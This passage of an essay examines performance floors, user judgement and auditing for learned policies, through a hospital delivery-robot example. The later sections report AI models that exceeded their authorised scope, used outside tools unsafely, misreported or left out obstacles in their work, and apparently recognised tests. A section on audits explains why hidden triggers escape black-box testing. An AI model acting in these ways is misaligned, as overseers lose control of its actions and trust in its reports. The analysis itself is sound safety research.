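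Existing experiments don't settle how competent candidates must be before the user is asked about them. Hu and colleagues found that exploratory questions did harm, but Driss and colleagues found that varied policies helped, especially in a maze where the first promising region was a dead end. Neither group asked the same questions with and without requiring a minimum level of true task performance.

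A designer can sometimes avoid the choice by setting one standard for policies that appear in questions and a higher one for policies that can be deployed. The hospital could ask a nurse to compare B with D, use her answer to estimate her weights, and then recommend only policies that deliver at least 65% of their loads on time. It should tell her that D is not available, or she may reasonably expect to get it. Her answer is also useful only if she trades punctuality against quiet the same way at both levels of performance. A nurse who refuses any robot that is usually late will reject D however much she values quiet, and a system that assumes linear weights will then give quiet too low a weight.

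## Whether users can judge the policies they are offered

All four approaches depend on someone's judgement. Users judge the options when a system learns from their comparisons, and designers judge what is good enough when they set a minimum. A nurse's answers, for example, are useful only if she can tell from what she sees how a robot will behave on her ward. Most experiments on these methods avoid this difficulty because their simulated users know the true utility of every option, and any errors they make are random.

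### Judging whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested people's judgement directly. Participants watched an agent move round a grid with coloured balls, lava and a goal. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

The researchers trained six policies beforehand, each with different weights on these features. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the current policy and corrected the moves she disagreed with. The system then searched among similar policies for the one that best matched her corrections so far and offered it as an update. The instructions warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

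The study recruited 308 people and analysed data from 280, in four groups. One group of 69 could not refuse the update and only received a notice that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new policies side by side before choosing one. Of these, 62 people saw the policies on the board where they had given their corrections, and 76 saw them on a random board from a set of 18. The remaining 73 saw a "salient contrast", a board chosen because the two policies' scores differed most there.

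When an update made the agent worse, participants who saw the salient contrast picked the policy with the better average over all 18 boards 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the feedback board. The feedback-board group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. The two groups differed little on updates that improved the agent. Solomon and colleagues attribute the mistakes to participants tending to assume that feedback always improves an agent.

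That is probably only part of the explanation. In the group without a choice, 74% of updates raised the score on the feedback board, but only 65% raised the average over all boards. At least a quarter of the updates that failed to raise the average therefore did raise the score on the feedback board. A participant who accepted one of these had understood the demonstration correctly, but the demonstration came from an unrepresentative board.

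Participants were also poor judges of which demonstrations helped them. Overall satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the feedback board agreed more strongly that they could see how their corrections had changed the agent, with an average rating of 5.06 compared with 4.55 for the salient contrast. A hospital that asked its nurses which kind of demonstration they preferred might well choose the less useful one.

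Better choices led to better agents, with the final policies averaging 9.77 points in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group without a choice. Participants then decided whether to play a last round for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play it. In the salient-contrast group alone, the people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves.

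The researchers defined a better policy by the points they had assigned, so the study doesn't show whether people can recognise a policy that suits their own tastes. They also used those points to find the salient board. A real system would have to use its estimate of the user's weights, and if that estimate misses the user's preference for quiet, the system won't single out the corridor where one robot is much noisier than the other. Showing the largest difference can also mislead users. An update that gains one point on 17 boards and loses ten on the eighteenth is better on average, but the salient contrast shows only the large loss. The significance tests also seem to treat several choices by one participant as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

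### What a few demonstrations leave out

Choosing demonstrations carefully is harder still when failures are rare and nobody knows what triggers them. If a hospital robot fails in 2% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs contain no failure is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a robot fails on 2% of its deliveries, a nurse who watches ten runs will see no failures 82% of the time. At 100 deliveries a day, the robot will fail about twice a day. She would have to watch 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the same level of confidence, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

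Comparing robots from a few runs is also unreliable. If one robot fails in 2% of runs and another in 4%, and the nurse watches ten runs of each, she will see the same number of failures from both 59% of the time, usually none. The better robot will have fewer failures 28% of the time, and the worse robot 13% of the time. So when she sees a difference, the worse robot looks better in about three cases out of ten.

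If failures matter a great deal to the nurse but she never sees one, a system that learns from her answers will infer that she hardly minds them. More answers based on equally short demonstrations would only make the system more confident in this mistake.

The designer can avoid much of this by running each policy a thousand times in simulation, then showing the nurse examples and telling her how often it failed. Shao and colleagues' method does something similar by attaching a probability to each run it shows. Without the probability, a nurse who saw one crash among ten clips might conclude that the policy fails 10% of the time. Simulation helps only if it resembles the ward. If every run simulates a quiet morning, the designer can't learn from them about failures that occur when the corridors are full.

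For some policies, a program can check every case, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong decision tree after 50 perfect test runs. Test runs alone can miss failures, since a policy that fails 2% of the time still has a 36% chance of passing all 50.

### Auditing near-optimal policies

A hospital could also hire an auditor to test the policy directly. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) consider an auditor who can choose any state and see exactly what the policy does there. The auditor knows that the policy is one of M candidates, all with near-optimal return, and must identify which.

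Imagine a hospital with 1,024 rooms and 1,024 candidate policies. Each policy has one room of its own where it does something unusual that costs no time, and everywhere else they all behave alike. A question about one room then tests only one candidate. In general, if the answer about any state can single out at most b candidates, the probability of identifying the policy with n questions is at most

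(nb + 1) / M

The questions test at most nb candidates, so the probability that the deployed policy is among them is at most nb/M. If it isn't, every answer has been the usual one, and the auditor has to guess among the candidates that remain. Guessing adds 1/M to the probability of success. With b = 1 and M = 1,024, the auditor needs 921 questions to be right 90% of the time.

The number of questions is proportional to the number of candidates. Shihab and colleagues define capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of clearly different patterns of behaviour among the near-optimal policies, so each additional unit of capacity doubles the number of questions. The hospital's 1,024 policies have a capacity of 10.

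High capacity alone does not make auditing hard. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, all equally good, but an auditor can identify the policy's route with 14 questions by following it step by step. Half the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of them. Auditing becomes hard only when the policies also differ in so few places that most questions don't help the auditor tell them apart.

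The result applies only to auditors who can't look inside the policy, so it doesn't cover small decision trees or policies that a program can verify. An auditor worried about one place, such as the isolation ward, can ask about the states around its door. Unwanted behaviour is hard to find when the auditor doesn't know where to look, for example when someone has planted a hidden trigger. Shihab and colleagues built their example to isolate this difficulty and don't claim that ordinary training usually produces such policies.

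Auditing takes longer if the auditor sees only individual actions and the policy is partly random. Suppose a robot should turn left half the time at each of 64 junctions, but at one unknown junction it may turn left 52% of the time. Detecting this takes on the order of 64/0.02² = 160,000 observations.

One remedy is to penalise policies for behaving differently from a trusted reference policy. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 equally short routes, a moderate penalty left 16 near-optimal routes and a stronger one left only the reference. But the penalty removes the variety that methods such as DOMiNO create to give users a choice. A hospital that wants to offer its staff many different robots has to accept more auditing, and it also needs a reference policy it has good reason to trust.

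### Who should set the floor

Users and auditors can both miss rare failures, so a performance floor has to exclude some policies that look acceptable to them. Somebody must decide how high to set the floor, and this decision matters most when failures harm people other than the user.

The argument for letting users decide is that they know how much a loss of performance matters to them. Someone who accepts a slower vacuum cleaner because it is quiet gives up only their own time, and nobody else has a better claim to decide. The argument is much weaker on a hospital ward. If a nurse accepts late deliveries in return for quiet, a patient's blood sample may spoil, and the patient has not agreed to that risk.

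Developers know more than users about how their systems fail because they can run thousands of tests, and they can fix or withhold a system before releasing it. The venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, has said of AI in general that the companies themselves should manage any safety risks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

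OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of such self-imposed rules. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the required standard. These rules set a minimum for safeguards, not for task performance. Their main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the model has passed and loses money if it delays a release.

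A regulator can represent people who neither buy nor sell the system. It can also hold competitors to the same standard, so that a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that 22 scientists and other experts, some of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked policymakers to place auditors in AI companies and set "concrete safety requirements". Opponents argue that restricting AI research could let China overtake the United States. Regulators also know less about each setting. A single punctuality standard for all hospital robots could be too strict for one that carries post and too lax for one that carries blood.

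The hospital doesn't have to choose one of these answers, because several minimum standards can apply at once. The regulator could set a minimum that protects patients, and the developer could add stricter limits on failures that only its own tests reveal. Nurses would then choose among the robots that meet both standards. They could demand higher performance than the rules require, but they couldn't accept less protection for patients in exchange for a quieter corridor.

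### Authorised scope as a preference

People who give an agent a task often limit what it may do. For example, a user might let an agent edit her program but not her database, or read her email but not send any. These limits are preferences about how the agent does the task, and an agent can do the task well and still break them. Breaking a limit may even be the quickest way to finish.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. However, it also went ahead without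 asking the user's permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI shelved it partly because it did not always tell users the truth about what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed in a statement quoted by CBS News that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work. A score based only on finished tasks would have favoured the model. OpenAI in effect required it to meet a minimum standard for this behaviour, so finishing more tasks could not make up for exceeding its authorised scope.

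Inaccurate reports also make the user's judgement less reliable. After a long task, she rarely checks every step and mostly relies on the agent's summary. If the agent did something she had forbidden and the summary leaves it out, her approval is not evidence that the agent respected her limits. A system that learns from her approval would then be rewarded for breaking them.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task becomes difficult. Other results suggest better training can avoid at least part of this trade-off. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in deployment, went beyond the authorised target 48%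 of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October, scored 15 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Terra on a benchmark of professional tasks. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra is also more likely to stay within scope.

These are the company's own measurements, and an outside test had a different result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The results may both be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. A rate of 0% also means little without the number of runs, since a model with a true violation rate of about 3% could still complete 100 runs without a violation. The disagreement strengthens the case for having someone other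 than the developer check whether a model meets the floor.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company had recently resumed training its most capable models, which it paused in September after a series of incidents, and had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore accepted some regression in reporting, and users can't tell from a phrase like "the bar" how much it will accept.

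The same report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested. The calculation for the hospital robot assumed that the robot fails as often in demonstrations as on the ward. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, that assumption is false, and even thousands of perfect test runs can't rule out frequent violations in use.

Users can reduce the risk by stating their limits more clearly. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers to specify the outcome they want and the decisions that need the user. OpenAI's suggested instructions let the model make reversible assumptions as long as it reports them, but tell it to check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. This rule also covers some actions the user didn't think to forbid. The delay from checking can be small, because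 a developer can let the model continue with the parts that don't depend on the answer.
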